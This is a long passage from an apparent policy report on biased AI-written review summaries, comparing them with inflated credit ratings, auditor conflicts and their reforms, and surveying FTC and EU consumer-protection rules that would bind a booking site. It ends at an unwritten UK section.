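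Counting changes in both directions can also make a bad remedy look good. The most effective remedy tested on Llama 3 8B made the model less likely to choose negative words. This reduced the share of changed summaries from 14.5% to 13.6%, but a booking site that adopted it would be suppressing complaints. Telling the model to be unbiased and not alter the sentiment raised the share to 15.2%.

These results don't contradict Quan and Shen's, because condensing one customer's opinion is a different task from combining a hundred guests'. A model can report each review fairly and still choose the wrong points to include when it combines many of them.

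### Summaries that sellers consider too harsh

Soon after Amazon introduced AI review summaries in August 2023, sellers complained that the summaries overstated criticism. *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales*, a Bloomberg report published in The Star later that year, describes a board game rated 4.7 stars by more than 500 shoppers. Only four reviews criticized its ease of use, but that criticism took up about a third of the summary. A consultant to sellers said that one client's summary described some customers as finding the product poor quality, although less than 2% of its ratings were critical.

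Sellers have little reason to report a summary that is too favorable, so their complaints can't show whether Amazon's summaries are biased for or against products. Bloomberg checked dozens of summaries and found them inconsistent. The summary for a set of mason jars mentioned rusty lids, which 16 customers had reported among more than 3,000 ratings (about 0.5%). The summary for a backpack left out its poor-quality straps, although more than 900 customers had complained about them among 21,315 ratings (about 4%).

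An Amazon spokesperson replied that the company had heard very few concerns and that the feature was increasing sellers' sales. Amazon has since had three years to improve the feature.

### Why fake reviews can get extra weight

In the month the summaries appeared, marketing professor Brett Hollenbeck predicted that sellers would immediately try to manipulate them with fake reviews, according to Marketplace's *Can AI product review summaries help us make better purchase decisions* (2023). Zhai and Ching argue that Amazon's reliance on common themes makes this easier, because people paid to praise a product tend to write about the same general merits, while genuine customers write about more varied things.

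Zhai and Ching checked this on older Amazon reviews, using earlier research to identify the probable fakes. The fakes were longer, averaging 61 words against 45 for the other reviews, and more similar to each other. They were also slightly more positive than genuine five-star reviews. When Zhai and Ching grouped the reviews with a common theme-finding method, 50% of the fakes shared a theme with other reviews, compared with 42% of the genuine ones.

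That difference alone amplifies fake reviews modestly. If 20 of a product's 100 reviews are fake, about 10 fake reviews and 34 genuine ones will count toward the themes, raising the fake share from 20% to 23%. The fake reviews' more positive wording raises the themes' sentiment further.

Zhai and Ching next looked at 16,921 products that Amazon displayed in September 2025. They couldn't tell which reviews were fake, so they used two rough indicators. One was whether Amazon sold the product itself, because it rarely buys fake reviews for such products. The other was a grade from RateBud, a commercial service that rates how credible each product's reviews look. After accounting for the distribution of star ratings and comparing products on the same page of search results, they found that summaries were about 0.07 stars less favorable for products sold by Amazon than for those sold by others.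 Among the other sellers' products, summaries were about 0.1 stars more favorable when RateBud gave the reviews a poor grade.

The difference between Amazon's products and those of other sellers disappeared above a price of $100. Sellers usually refund the purchase price to people who write fake reviews, so faking reviews of expensive products costs more. This supports the explanation involving fake reviews, although products at different prices also differ in other ways.

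The fake reviews themselves are manipulation, but the extra weight that the summarizer gives them is general positivity bias.

Zhai and Ching also estimate that after Amazon introduced the summaries, the sales rank of products with suspicious reviews improved by about 20% compared with other products. The sales rank of Amazon's own products worsened by about 10% compared with other sellers' products. Neither difference was developing before the summaries were introduced. But the sales result is weaker evidence than the result on sentiment, because the sales data run from 2022 to 2024, while the products and their RateBud grades come from 2025. A seller that started buying fake reviews in late 2023 could have gained sales and later received a poor grade even if the AI summaries had no effect.

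### What favorable summaries do to buyers

Adding an AI summary of reviews seems to increase sales. In a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com, Wang, Tong and Dong (2025), in *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews*, found that AI summaries raised hotel purchase rates and led users to read fewer detailed reviews and look at more hotels. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?*, used data on 3,781 Amazon products and reached a similar conclusion about purchases. Neither result shows whether a more favorable summary sells more than a fair one.

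Alessa and colleagues had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people who read the summaries would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for people who read the original reviews. The summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

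The university's announcement says customers were "32% more likely" to buy after reading a summary, but that figure is the difference in percentage points. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* gives the exact shares who chose the product as 83.7% after reading a summary and 52.3% after reading the original reviews, so summary readers were 60% more likely to choose it. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* adds that participants chose between two manufacturers' products. If so, random choice would give 50%, and the original reviews had almost no effect in either direction.

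The experiment used only summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review positive, so neither percentage applies to summaries in general. In the earlier version's Amazon results, about 4% of each model's summaries made this change. If those summaries raise purchases by 31 percentage points and the rest have no effect, the average increase is about 1.3 points. The experiment shows that a badly distorted summary can change what people choose, but not that a typical summary does.

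*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment with real purchases. For nine months, an Asian car-selling site randomly assigned 152,634 users to one of seven versions of its pages, with between 21,000 and 23,000 users in each group. One version had no summary. The other six combined two kinds of summary (strengths and weaknesses, or strengths alone) with three labeling conditions (attributed to AI, attributed to a human editor, or no label).

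| Summary | Label | Requests to meet a dealer | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,741 | 60 |
| Balanced | None | 1,752 | 70 |
| Balanced | Human editor | 1,709 | 97 |
| Balanced | AI | 2,164 | 38 |
| Strengths only | None | 1,934 | 85 |
| Strengths only | Human editor | 1,905 | 110 |
| Strengths only | AI | 1,768 | 87 |

Without a label, summaries that left out the weaknesses were followed by 85 purchases, compared with 70 for summaries that included them. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, and Choi and colleagues found no significant effect on purchases. The increase in requests to meet a dealer, from 1,752 to 1,934, is more convincing.

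The AI label made the largest difference. Balanced summaries with the label produced the most requests but the fewest purchases. Choi and colleagues suggest that buyers assume AI summaries reflect many reviews, so the strengths make them want to investigate a car, but the weaknesses worry them too much when they are about to spend around $62,000. But with strengths-only summaries, the label made almost no difference to purchases (87 compared with 85).

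Holtz doubts that the experiment establishes a general effect of AI labels, since the pattern appears in only a couple of the groups. Seven groups allow 21 comparisons for each outcome, so about one should look significant by chance even if the summaries and labels had no effect. He also suggests accounting for possible correlation between purchases of the same car. Analyzing the effects of content and label separately would use the data better than analyzing each combination as its own treatment.

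Among people who saw the AI label, summaries without weaknesses led to 87 purchases and balanced summaries to 38. If the result holds up, a site that labels its summaries as AI-written would have more to gain from leaving out complaints than a site that doesn't label them.

Readers might be able to correct a misleading summary by looking at the reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people descriptions, AI summaries and reviews of four Amazon products, including a camera and garbage bags, and asked whether they would buy each one for a friend. Some people saw the summary before the reviews, and others saw it after. The first source people saw influenced their opinion most. Reviews could still change an opinion that a summary had formed, but a summary couldn't change people's opinions once they had read the reviews.

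People also said the reviews were more helpful than the summary, even when the summary had influenced them more. The summary therefore has the most influence in its usual position, above the reviews.

In the experiment, negative summaries changed people's opinions more than positive ones. A site could therefore help a hotel more by omitting a complaint than by adding praise, but the experiment didn't test small omissions. Its negative summaries reversed nearly every point in a positive one, changing "praise the camera's picture quality" to "raise concerns" about it, so the results don't show how readers respond when a summary drops one complaint out of five.

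### Comparing clients with non-clients

None of these studies compares clients with non-clients on the same source material, so none measures client favoritism. Quan and Shen accounted for each hotel's rating, number of reviews, price tier and city, but not for whether it paid Tripadvisor.

Adding data on which hotels pay Tripadvisor would not be enough to show whether its summarizer favors them. The estimated gap was about 0.4 for the worst hotels and 0.2 for good ones. If 40% of paying hotels and 20% of non-paying hotels were among the worst, the average gap would be 0.28 for paying hotels and 0.24 for the others, even if the summarizer ignored payment. Someone could easily mistake that 0.04 difference for favoritism.

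Zhai and Ching's study comes closest to comparing businesses that pay the deployer with businesses that don't, because outside sellers pay Amazon fees and Amazon's own retail business does not. Outside sellers got more favorable summaries, which could in principle be a reward for those fees. But the difference disappeared for expensive products, where Amazon's percentage fees bring in more money, so fake reviews are the better explanation. Amazon also profits from the products it sells itself, so they are a poor stand-in for products from businesses that pay a deployer nothing.

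## What reforms of credit rating and auditing changed

Nobody appears to have tested a remedy for client favoritism in AI summaries, but governments have tried several against inflated credit ratings. The main American reform was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the European Union introduced rules in three stages between 2009 and 2013. Almost all of these rules left issuers paying for their own ratings and tried to limit the harm from that arrangement. The rules are hard to evaluate because many took effect within a few years of each other, and because investors had just lost heavily on AAA-rated securities and had their own reasons to be more careful.

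### Keeping analysts away from sales and consulting

Before the crisis, S&P gave commercial staff a say in its rating criteria. SEC rules now forbid this. Rules from 2009 bar analysts from negotiating fees. Under rules from 2014, an agency may not issue a rating if anyone who helped determine it or develop the method behind it also works in sales or is influenced by sales considerations.

According to a 2022 SEC order, S&P broke the rule in 2017. S&P had made a calculation error in its preliminary feedback to an issuer on a mortgage security, and commercial employees then pressed the analysts to rate the security in line with that feedback. S&P agreed to pay $20 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC can evidently enforce the rule, but one case is a poor guide to how often analysts give way undetected. No study seems to have isolated the rule's effect on ratings.

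The SEC also bars an agency from rating a company or security if the agency advised on its structure, but agencies may still sell their clients many other services. *Possible bias in ratings when rating agencies perform consulting services* (Baghai and Becker, 2016) cites an SEC report's concerns that an agency might inflate a rating to win consulting work, and that a client that buys a lot of consulting might demand a better rating. The paper suggests either banning such services or making agencies disclose the fees, as companies already disclose what they pay their auditors.

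Auditing reforms went further than credit rating reforms. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it. Andersen failed to stop the accounting fraud that destroyed Enron the following year. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

The evidence that consulting had corrupted audits in general was weaker than the Enron case suggests. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that auditors who earned more from other services were no less likely to warn that a financially troubled company might not survive. The paper suggests that the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the fees. Indian rating agencies did favor their consulting clients, even though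 they kept consulting in separate subsidiaries, so the danger seems to depend on what other pressures keep the assessor honest.

### Publishing records and sharing data

American rating agencies must now publish their methods, their rating histories and the share of companies in each grade that later defaulted. These rules are meant to help investors tell a careful agency from a generous one. However, a default record takes years to accumulate. Publishing a method also helps issuers design securities that exploit its weaknesses, as bankers did with the agencies' software for rating collateralized debt obligations.

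India's disclosure rules let Baghai and Becker measure favoritism in credit ratings but did not end it. The favoritism appears in ratings that agencies issued after the rules took effect.

Another reform, the SEC's Rule 17g-5, was meant to let rival agencies check each other's ratings. Before the crisis, an issuer of structured securities gave its data only to the agencies it hired, so no other agency could publish a second opinion. Since 2010, the issuer has had to post the same data on a password-protected website that other agencies can use. An agency that thinks the hired agency's rating is too generous can publish its own without being asked.

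Agencies have published very few unrequested ratings under the rule. It gives them the data, but nobody pays them for the analysis, and a harsh rating might annoy an issuer whose business they want. An agency that looks at the data for ten or more deals in a year must also rate at least a tenth of them, so looking can commit it to unpaid work.

### Requiring two ratings in Europe

A regulator can require issuers who hide bad ratings to publish more than one agency's rating. Since mid-2013, issuers of structured securities in the EU have had to obtain and publish ratings from at least two independent agencies. The agencies also report their ratings to the European regulator, which publishes them on one website. Anyone can then see whether one agency is consistently more generous, or whether two agencies agree suspiciously often.

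Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, looked for effects of these reforms in the prices of 12,469 European tranches issued between 1998 and 2018. They couldn't observe shopping or catering directly, so they examined how much extra interest investors demanded on tranches with similar ratings and features. Investors should demand more when they see only one rating if they suspect that the issuer has hidden a bad one, and more when the agencies' ratings match if they suspect catering.

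The table converts their main estimates into percentages.

| Comparison | Extra interest, 1998–2007 | Extra interest, 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more ratings, compared with one | 19% lower | No clear difference |
| Three ratings, compared with two | 22% lower | 26% lower |
| Matching ratings, compared with differing ones | 19% higher | No clear difference |

The sign of catering disappeared after the reforms, but a sign of shopping remained. The rule requires only two ratings, so an issuer that asks three agencies can still withhold the lowest rating. Investors also continued to accept lower interest on AAA tranches with more than one rating. The agencies agreed less often after the reforms, with matching ratings for about 75% of tranches from 2014 to 2018, compared with about 85% during the credit boom.

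The finding that catering faded is less secure than it looks. Karimov and colleagues also compared tranches matched on size, maturity and other features. In that comparison, agreement between ratings added 8.9 basis points of interest before 2008 and 8.1 after 2013, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. This method therefore found no clear catering before 2008 that could have faded later. It also implies that after 2013 investors demanded about 108 basis points more from tranches with several ratings than from tranches with one, which is hard to believe when the average for the whole sample was only 129.

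It is also unclear how widely issuers obeyed the rule requiring two ratings. Tranches with a single rating made up 13% of the sample before 2008 and 20% after 2013, when the rule was in force. Karimov and colleagues blame uneven enforcement by national authorities. But they counted only ratings from S&P, Moody's and Fitch, so a tranche with a second rating from a smaller agency would be counted as having only one.

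Karimov and colleagues acknowledge that the crisis might have made issuers and investors more cautious even without new rules. They left out the years 2008 to 2013 to avoid the worst of the disruption, but this doesn't help separate the two explanations, since the crisis and the reforms both happened in those years. Prices also reflect only what investors believed, so investors who wrongly trusted the new rules would have stopped demanding extra interest too.

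### Lawsuits, fines and settlements

Rating agencies had long persuaded American courts to treat their ratings as opinions protected by free speech. Dodd-Frank made the agencies easier to sue and removed an exemption that had protected them when issuers quoted ratings in the official documents for a new security. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. The law required the documents for some securities to include a rating, so issuers could not sell new ones until the SEC allowed them to leave it out. According to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the SEC effectively restored the agencies' protection.

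Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, studied corporate bond ratings before and after the law. Ratings fell but did not become more accurate. Agencies gave more false warnings, rating more companies below investment grade that did not default within a year. Stock and bond prices also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that investors learned less from them.

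Their explanation is that an agency suspected of being too generous can protect itself by being too harsh. An undeserved BBB might lead to a lawsuit, while an undeserved BB probably won't. This fits their finding that the effects were larger in industries where Fitch had a small market share and S&P and Moody's therefore had more reputation to protect. Legal pressure had made the agencies more cautious but no better at telling safe companies from risky ones.

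S&P reached a settlement in 2015, and Moody's reached one of about $864 million with the Justice Department and a group of states in January 2017. Herpfer and Maturana (2026) found in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* that these payments did not prevent rating inflation.

Herpfer and Maturana studied loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls. If a company has borrowed $500 million on such terms, a downgrade that adds 0.25 percentage points to the rate costs it $1.25 million a year. They found that rating agencies were less likely to downgrade a company when doing so would raise the company's borrowing costs, and were slower when they did downgrade. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients.

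The banks that made the loans seem to have understood the rating agencies' conflict of interest. They charged for it, and they were more likely to sell the loans where it was greatest. The investors who bought those loans allowed for it less.

Rating agencies may have kept favoring some clients even though ratings fell after Dodd-Frank. Suppose an agency rates ordinary companies BBB and gives the clients that pay it most BBB+ for the same level of risk. If fear of lawsuits makes it lower every rating by one notch, the ordinary companies get BBB− and the top-paying clients get BBB. The agency has become stricter, but it still rates its top-paying clients one notch higher for the same risk.

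Damage to an agency's reputation can even make its ratings more generous. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* cites a study by Baghai and Becker, which found that after S&P had to withdraw ratings because of errors, it recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. Issuers choose which agency to hire, so an agency that has lost business needs to win them back.

### A board that would choose the agency

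In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a more radical change, Senator Al Franken's proposal for a board that would assign an agency to give each new structured security its first rating. Investors would hold a majority on the board. The issuer would still pay but could no longer choose the agency. The board could assign agencies at random or give more work to those with better records.

The proposal would remove the cause of catering, because an agency would gain nothing by pleasing the issuer. It would do less to prevent shopping, because an issuer that disliked its assigned rating could still buy others. But the issuer could not hide the assigned rating, so investors would at least see it alongside any others.

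When negotiators from the House and the Senate combined their bills, they replaced the board with a study and left the SEC to decide whether to act on it. SEC staff published the study in December 2012. It covered several objections:

- An agency with guaranteed work might have less reason to invest in good analysis.
- Rewarding accuracy would require the board to judge it, and defaults are too rare and too slow to give a quick answer.
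- Investors might take an assigned rating as a government endorsement and rely on it even more.
- The board might assign a complex security to an agency that lacked the expertise to rate it.

The staff proposed a public discussion of the options rather than recommending the board. The SEC held that discussion in May 2013, and the rules it adopted in 2014 still let issuers choose their rating agencies.

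The first two objections are the most serious, and they are related. If the board can't tell which agencies are accurate, it can't punish a lazy one by giving it less work. A board that assigns work therefore needs some way to check the results. An experiment with environmental auditors in India included both assignment and checks.

### Randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat

Many factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The factory traditionally chose and paid its own auditor, just as a bond issuer chooses its rating agency. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They randomly divided 473 factories into a group that kept the old system and a group with new rules:

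1. Chance decided which auditor went to which factory.
2. A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Engineers from independent colleges rechecked some of the auditors' readings without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit.

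Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied with a limit. Some firms audited factories under both the old and new rules, and they reported more honestly under the new ones, so the difference came from the rules and not from better auditors.

The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut pollution the most. They had little reason to clean up while they could pay for a passing audit. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

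The experiment tested the four changes mostly as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. An auditor paid the same whatever it reports has no reason to lie, but it also has no reason to climb a chimney and take a reading. The rechecks and the accuracy bonus gave auditors a reason to do so. Both were possible because an engineer can measure the same chimney again soon afterward. A rating agency's mistakes may take years to appear, so a board for credit ratings would have had a much harder job. Someone can compare an AI summary with the reviews on the day it appears, so in this respect it is closer to a chimney reading than to a credit rating.

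### When the reader pays for the rating

Another way to remove the conflict is to charge investors, as agencies did before the 1970s. An agency paid by the people who use its ratings should want them to be accurate, and S&P's ratings were stricter before it began charging issuers.

*Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), by two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, studies a case where the opposite happened: *private letter ratings*, which an agency discloses only to the party that pays or to a small group of investors. American life insurers' holdings of bonds with these ratings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, according to Institutional Investor. Most of the new ratings come from smaller agencies, which rated about 7,000 private securities in 2023, up from roughly 2,000 in 2019.

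An insurer wants to know whether a bond is safe, but it also wants its regulator to treat the bond as safe, because a higher rating lowers the capital the insurer must hold. For a $100 million bond, the requirement is about $1.5 million at BBB, $3.2 million at BB+ and $6.0 million at BB−. If one agency would rate the bond BB+ and another BBB, the BBB rating frees about $1.7 million that the insurer can pay out to its owners or invest elsewhere.

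Drexler and Polacek found that bonds with private letter ratings paid 126 basis points more interest than similar bonds with the same public rating. That is about the difference in interest between bonds rated A− and BBB−, which are three notches apart. Part of the extra interest compensates insurers for holding bonds that are hard to sell, so Drexler and Polacek also looked at defaults, counting a bond as defaulted if insurers reported it at a grade equivalent to CC or below.

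Between 2021 and 2025, investment-grade bonds with private ratings defaulted at 0.43% a year, compared with 0.09% for those with public ratings. After accounting for other differences, Drexler and Polacek estimate that private ratings were about one notch too high overall and about three notches too high among safer bonds. They found no overrating among riskier bonds. These estimates are based on only 64 defaults of privately rated bonds, and the overall difference is only weakly significant.

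Once Drexler and Polacek accounted for the interest rate at which insurers had bought each bond, private ratings no longer predicted extra defaults. The interest compensated insurers for the true risk, so the flattering ratings probably didn't mislead them. They collected the interest of a risky bond while holding only the capital required for a safer one.

Insurers' response to a change in the capital rules makes this motive more plausible. Until 2021, regulators sorted bonds into six broad classes, so an A− bond required no more capital than an AAA one. They then switched to 20 finer grades, which raised requirements for some insurers much more than for others. Soon after regulators announced the change in 2017, large insurers that stood to lose more from it began buying more privately rated bonds. Confidentiality alone, which some insurers give as their reason for using private ratings,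 doesn't obviously explain this pattern.

Insurers don't always pay for these ratings themselves. KBRA, one of the main agencies in this market, states that it also receives payment from issuers and underwriters, so the case is an imperfect test of charging readers. It does show that readers who pay will want an accurate answer only if they bear the losses from a wrong one. If an insurer failed, policyholders would bear much of the loss.

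### The dispute over private ratings

Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School found in *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026) that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as assets with the same public rating, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. They estimated that private ratings were inflated by two to three notches and that insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital if the ratings were accurate.

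When insurers moved bonds from the regulators' own rating staff to a private agency, the new rating was higher more than four times as often as it was lower. Some of this would happen even with honest agencies, because the insurers, who use the ratings, were shopping for them and had little reason to move a bond unless they expected a better grade.

KBRA published a rebuttal within days (Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt, 2026). The company objected that the Columbia study measured losses in insurers' accounts, which can occur without a default, and counted a one-dollar loss the same as a loss of millions. It also pointed out that the data don't identify which agency rated each bond, so careful agencies share the blame with careless ones. Morningstar DBRS, another large provider of private ratings, called the study's conclusions "severely flawed". Both companies said they apply the same standards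 to public and private ratings.

KBRA has an interest in the outcome, but some of its objections are good. The Columbia team assumed that every private rating was two notches too high. According to Cox and colleagues, the team's strongest evidence came from bonds below investment grade, which make up only about 10% of privately rated holdings. They add that even the full estimate of about $4 billion is roughly 0.5% of the industry's capital. That is a fair reply to fears about the solvency of insurers as a whole, but it doesn't show that the ratings were accurate.

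The Chicago study answers the objection about accounting losses because it uses a measure closer to default. But it found inflation among safer bonds and none among riskier ones, which is puzzling because the Columbia evidence seems to be strongest for riskier bonds. Both studies cover a few mostly calm years with few losses, so it may take a recession to settle where the inflation is and how large it is.

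### Regulators that can overrule a rating

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates state insurance regulators, had noticed the problem earlier. In a report, its staff compared their own ratings of 109 securities with the private ratings those securities later received. The private ratings were three notches higher on average. After the industry objected, the NAIC withdrew the report for further editing and has not republished it.

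Regulators have since gained the power to challenge individual ratings. They adopted it in August 2024 and planned to start in January 2026, but KBRA's *Private Credit* reports that the start was delayed. The power was operational by August 2026, according to the minutes of the NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force* (2026).

*How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) describes how regulators can reject an agency's rating of a bond. If NAIC staff or a regulator thinks a rating is unreasonable, a committee of specialists decides whether to open a review. Insurers that hold the bond then have 45 days to send information and can ask for 45 more. The committee works out its own rating, and the review can continue only if the agency's rating differs from it by at least three notches. A group of regulators then hears both sides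 and votes. If it rejects the agency's rating, the insurer must use another agency's rating or the committee's.

This power could stop the most extreme ratings, and the threat of it may discourage others. But an agency that inflated every rating by two notches would never reach the threshold. Sonnichsen and colleagues expect regulators to use the power only in "the most egregious circumstances", so it would do little against a small, consistent bias.

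Requiring explanations may have done more. Since 2022, insurers have had to give regulators the agency's reasoning for each private rating, and since 2024 regulators have treated a bond without it like one rated CCC. Drexler and Polacek found that the link between the new capital rules and the use of private ratings peaked in 2021 and had disappeared by 2025. They credit both the required explanations and regulators' power to challenge ratings. That power can have worked only as a threat, because regulators could not yet use it. The link may also have disappeared because insurers had finished adjusting to the new rules.

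To detect a consistent bias, regulators would have to compare whole agencies. According to NAIC (2026) materials, regulators rely on many agencies without a formal process for checking whether a BBB from one means the same as a BBB from another. The NAIC has hired the accounting firm PwC to help design one. Regulators sent the draft back for revision in August 2026, after agencies and insurers had commented on it.

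## Rules that already bind the deployer

A booking site that favored hotels that pay it in its AI summaries would mostly be subject to general consumer protection law and newer rules on online reviews and AI-generated text. The developer of its language model may also impose conditions. Booking sites have no regulator like the one that can overrule an insurer's credit ratings.

### The American test for deception

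In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is *material*, which means likely to affect what they choose or do. A later policy (FTC, 2016) applies the same test to advertisements that look like independent content. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was deceived, and the test covers practices that mislead only a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

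Suppose the site's summary of guest reviews for the Larkspur, where 12 of 200 guests reported bedbugs, states that guests had no complaints about cleanliness. That statement is false, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. The site is reporting what guests wrote, which is a matter of fact, so it can't easily defend a phrase like "spotless rooms" as opinion or harmless exaggeration, which the FTC usually leaves alone. The same test applies whether the hotel's commission influenced the summary or the model simply made a mistake.

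A summary can also be true and leave out the bedbugs, as in "Guests like the central location and helpful staff." The FTC doesn't treat every omission as deceptive, even if the missing information would have helped consumers. An omission is deceptive when the rest of the text creates a false belief that the missing fact would have corrected. The case therefore depends on what travelers expect a summary to include. If they expect it to mention any serious problem that several guests reported, they will conclude that the hotel has none, but not if they expect only the most common themes.

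The FTC sometimes presumes what consumers believe and sometimes requires evidence of it. It once dismissed a complaint about unmarked crafts sold in Alaska because the FTC's own lawyers hadn't shown that buyers assumed Alaskans had made them by hand. So a case about the Larkspur could depend on a survey of what travelers expect from AI summaries.

Materiality would be easier to establish, since the FTC presumes that information about health and safety matters to consumers. It also considers information about quality likely to be material, which probably covers the 50 complaints about noise. A few complaints about slow breakfast service would be less certain to count as material.

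Linking to every review may not be a sufficient defense for the site. The FTC considers whether people can find the missing information elsewhere, but it also warns that accurate text may not correct a misleading headline, because many people only glance at the headline. That warning seems to apply to an AI summary placed above the reviews. A prominent note such as "covers only the most common themes" would be a better defense, because it changes what readers expect.

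The third case is an undisclosed payment. If the commission influenced the sentence "Guests love the helpful staff", the site has misled travelers about where the praise came from, and they would probably have trusted it less if they had known. If the commission didn't affect the text, the site has much less to disclose, and many travelers presumably know that booking sites earn commissions.

Only this last case depends on payment. A site that left bedbugs out of every hotel's summary, whether or not the hotel paid, could still be deceiving its readers, so the test can cover general positivity bias as well as client favoritism.

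### The comparison site that sold its rankings

The nearest precedent involves LendEDU, an American website that ranked student loans and other financial products. It told readers that its ratings were "completely objective and not influenced by compensation in any way", according to Delaware Business Now's *Feds sue Delaware-founded LendEDU over rating, endorsement practices* (2020). When one lender fell from first place to third, LendEDU's chief executive wrote in an email that the lender could return to first by paying $9.50 per click. Another executive later suggested raising the payment to $16.50.

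The FTC's *LendEDU; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020) alleges that LendEDU sold ranks, star ratings and positions in its tables, and that it added or removed companies depending on payment. It also alleges that employees, relatives, friends and other associates wrote or made up 90% of the 126 Trustpilot reviews of LendEDU.

After learning of the investigation, LendEDU added a notice suggesting that payments might affect its ratings. The FTC considered the notice insufficient, according to *New FTC Settlement Targets Fake Ratings and Reviews* (Mon, 2020). A booking site that only mentions its commissions somewhere might have the same problem, because a reader could learn that hotels pay the site without learning that payment changes the summaries.

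LendEDU settled for $350,000, about what it would have earned from 21,000 clicks at $16.50 each. The FTC's final order forbids the company to misrepresent how payment influences any of its content and requires it to disclose that influence, but doesn't stop it from selling rankings. Each violation of the order can cost LendEDU up to $43,280, according to the FTC's announcement of the settlement.

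A site that promised unbiased summaries while telling its model to soften criticism of hotels that pay extra would be doing much the same thing as LendEDU did with its rankings. But the case against LendEDU was unusually strong, because the company had made an explicit promise and its executives had put prices in emails. The case also ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on how far the principle extends. The FTC would have a much weaker case against a site that had promised nothing and whose favoritism came from an engineer's test of two sets of instructions.

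### The FTC's rule on consumer reviews

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) bans, among other practices, fake reviews, paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive, and reviews by company insiders who don't disclose their connection. It took effect on October 21, 2024, and lets courts impose civil penalties on businesses that knowingly break it.

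AI summaries probably fall outside most of this rule. In published answers to businesses, FTC staff explain that a consumer review is a consumer's own evaluation that is submitted to a site and published there. The summary doesn't fit that description because the site's model writes it. The ban on suppressing reviews probably doesn't apply either, because the 12 reports of bedbugs remain on the page. Another provision covers businesses that pass off their own review sites as independent, but it applies when a business reviews its own products, and the booking site doesn't own the Larkspur.

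According to the staff's answer about sorting reviews, a site that lists all its five-star reviews first doesn't break the rule, but arranging reviews so that people have trouble finding the negative ones could violate the general ban on deception. The same reasoning could apply to a summary that leaves out complaints, though the staff's answers don't address AI summaries and aren't binding.

### What the European Union requires

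The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which member states enforce through their own laws, gained several rules for online platforms in May 2022. The AI Act added duties on AI-generated text in 2026. All five duties below were in force by December 2026.

| Duty | In force since | Application to the Larkspur |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose payment for a higher place in search results | May 2022 | Covers an extra commission that raises the hotel's rank, but not its summary |
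| Explain the main ranking criteria and their relative importance | May 2022 | Covers the order of the hotels, but not the text about them |
| Don't misrepresent consumer reviews to promote a product | May 2022 | Could cover a summary that hides complaints |
| Mark AI-generated text so that software can recognize it | August 2026 for new systems, December 2026 for older ones | Shows that AI produced the summary, but not whether it is balanced |
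| Tell readers when AI wrote a text about a matter of public interest | August 2026 | Probably doesn't cover an ordinary hotel summary |

Booking.com publicly explains its ranking but not its AI summaries, probably in part because the first two duties apply to ranking and the law has no matching requirement for summaries.

Providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put their name on them, must mark AI-generated text. Systems already on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Deployers must tell readers when content is AI-generated, but according to COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*, this duty covers only deepfakes and text on matters of public interest. The European Commission (2026) discusses what "matters of public interest" means in its July guidelines. A summary of a company's safety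 record seems more likely to qualify than one of the Larkspur's breakfast.

The ban on misrepresenting reviews is the most promising of the five for dealing with favoritism. Lawmakers had in mind practices such as publishing good reviews and deleting bad ones. A summary that reports only the praise has a similar effect on someone who reads no further. The directive also bans misleading omissions in general, under a test close to the American one.

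### What the United Kingdom requires

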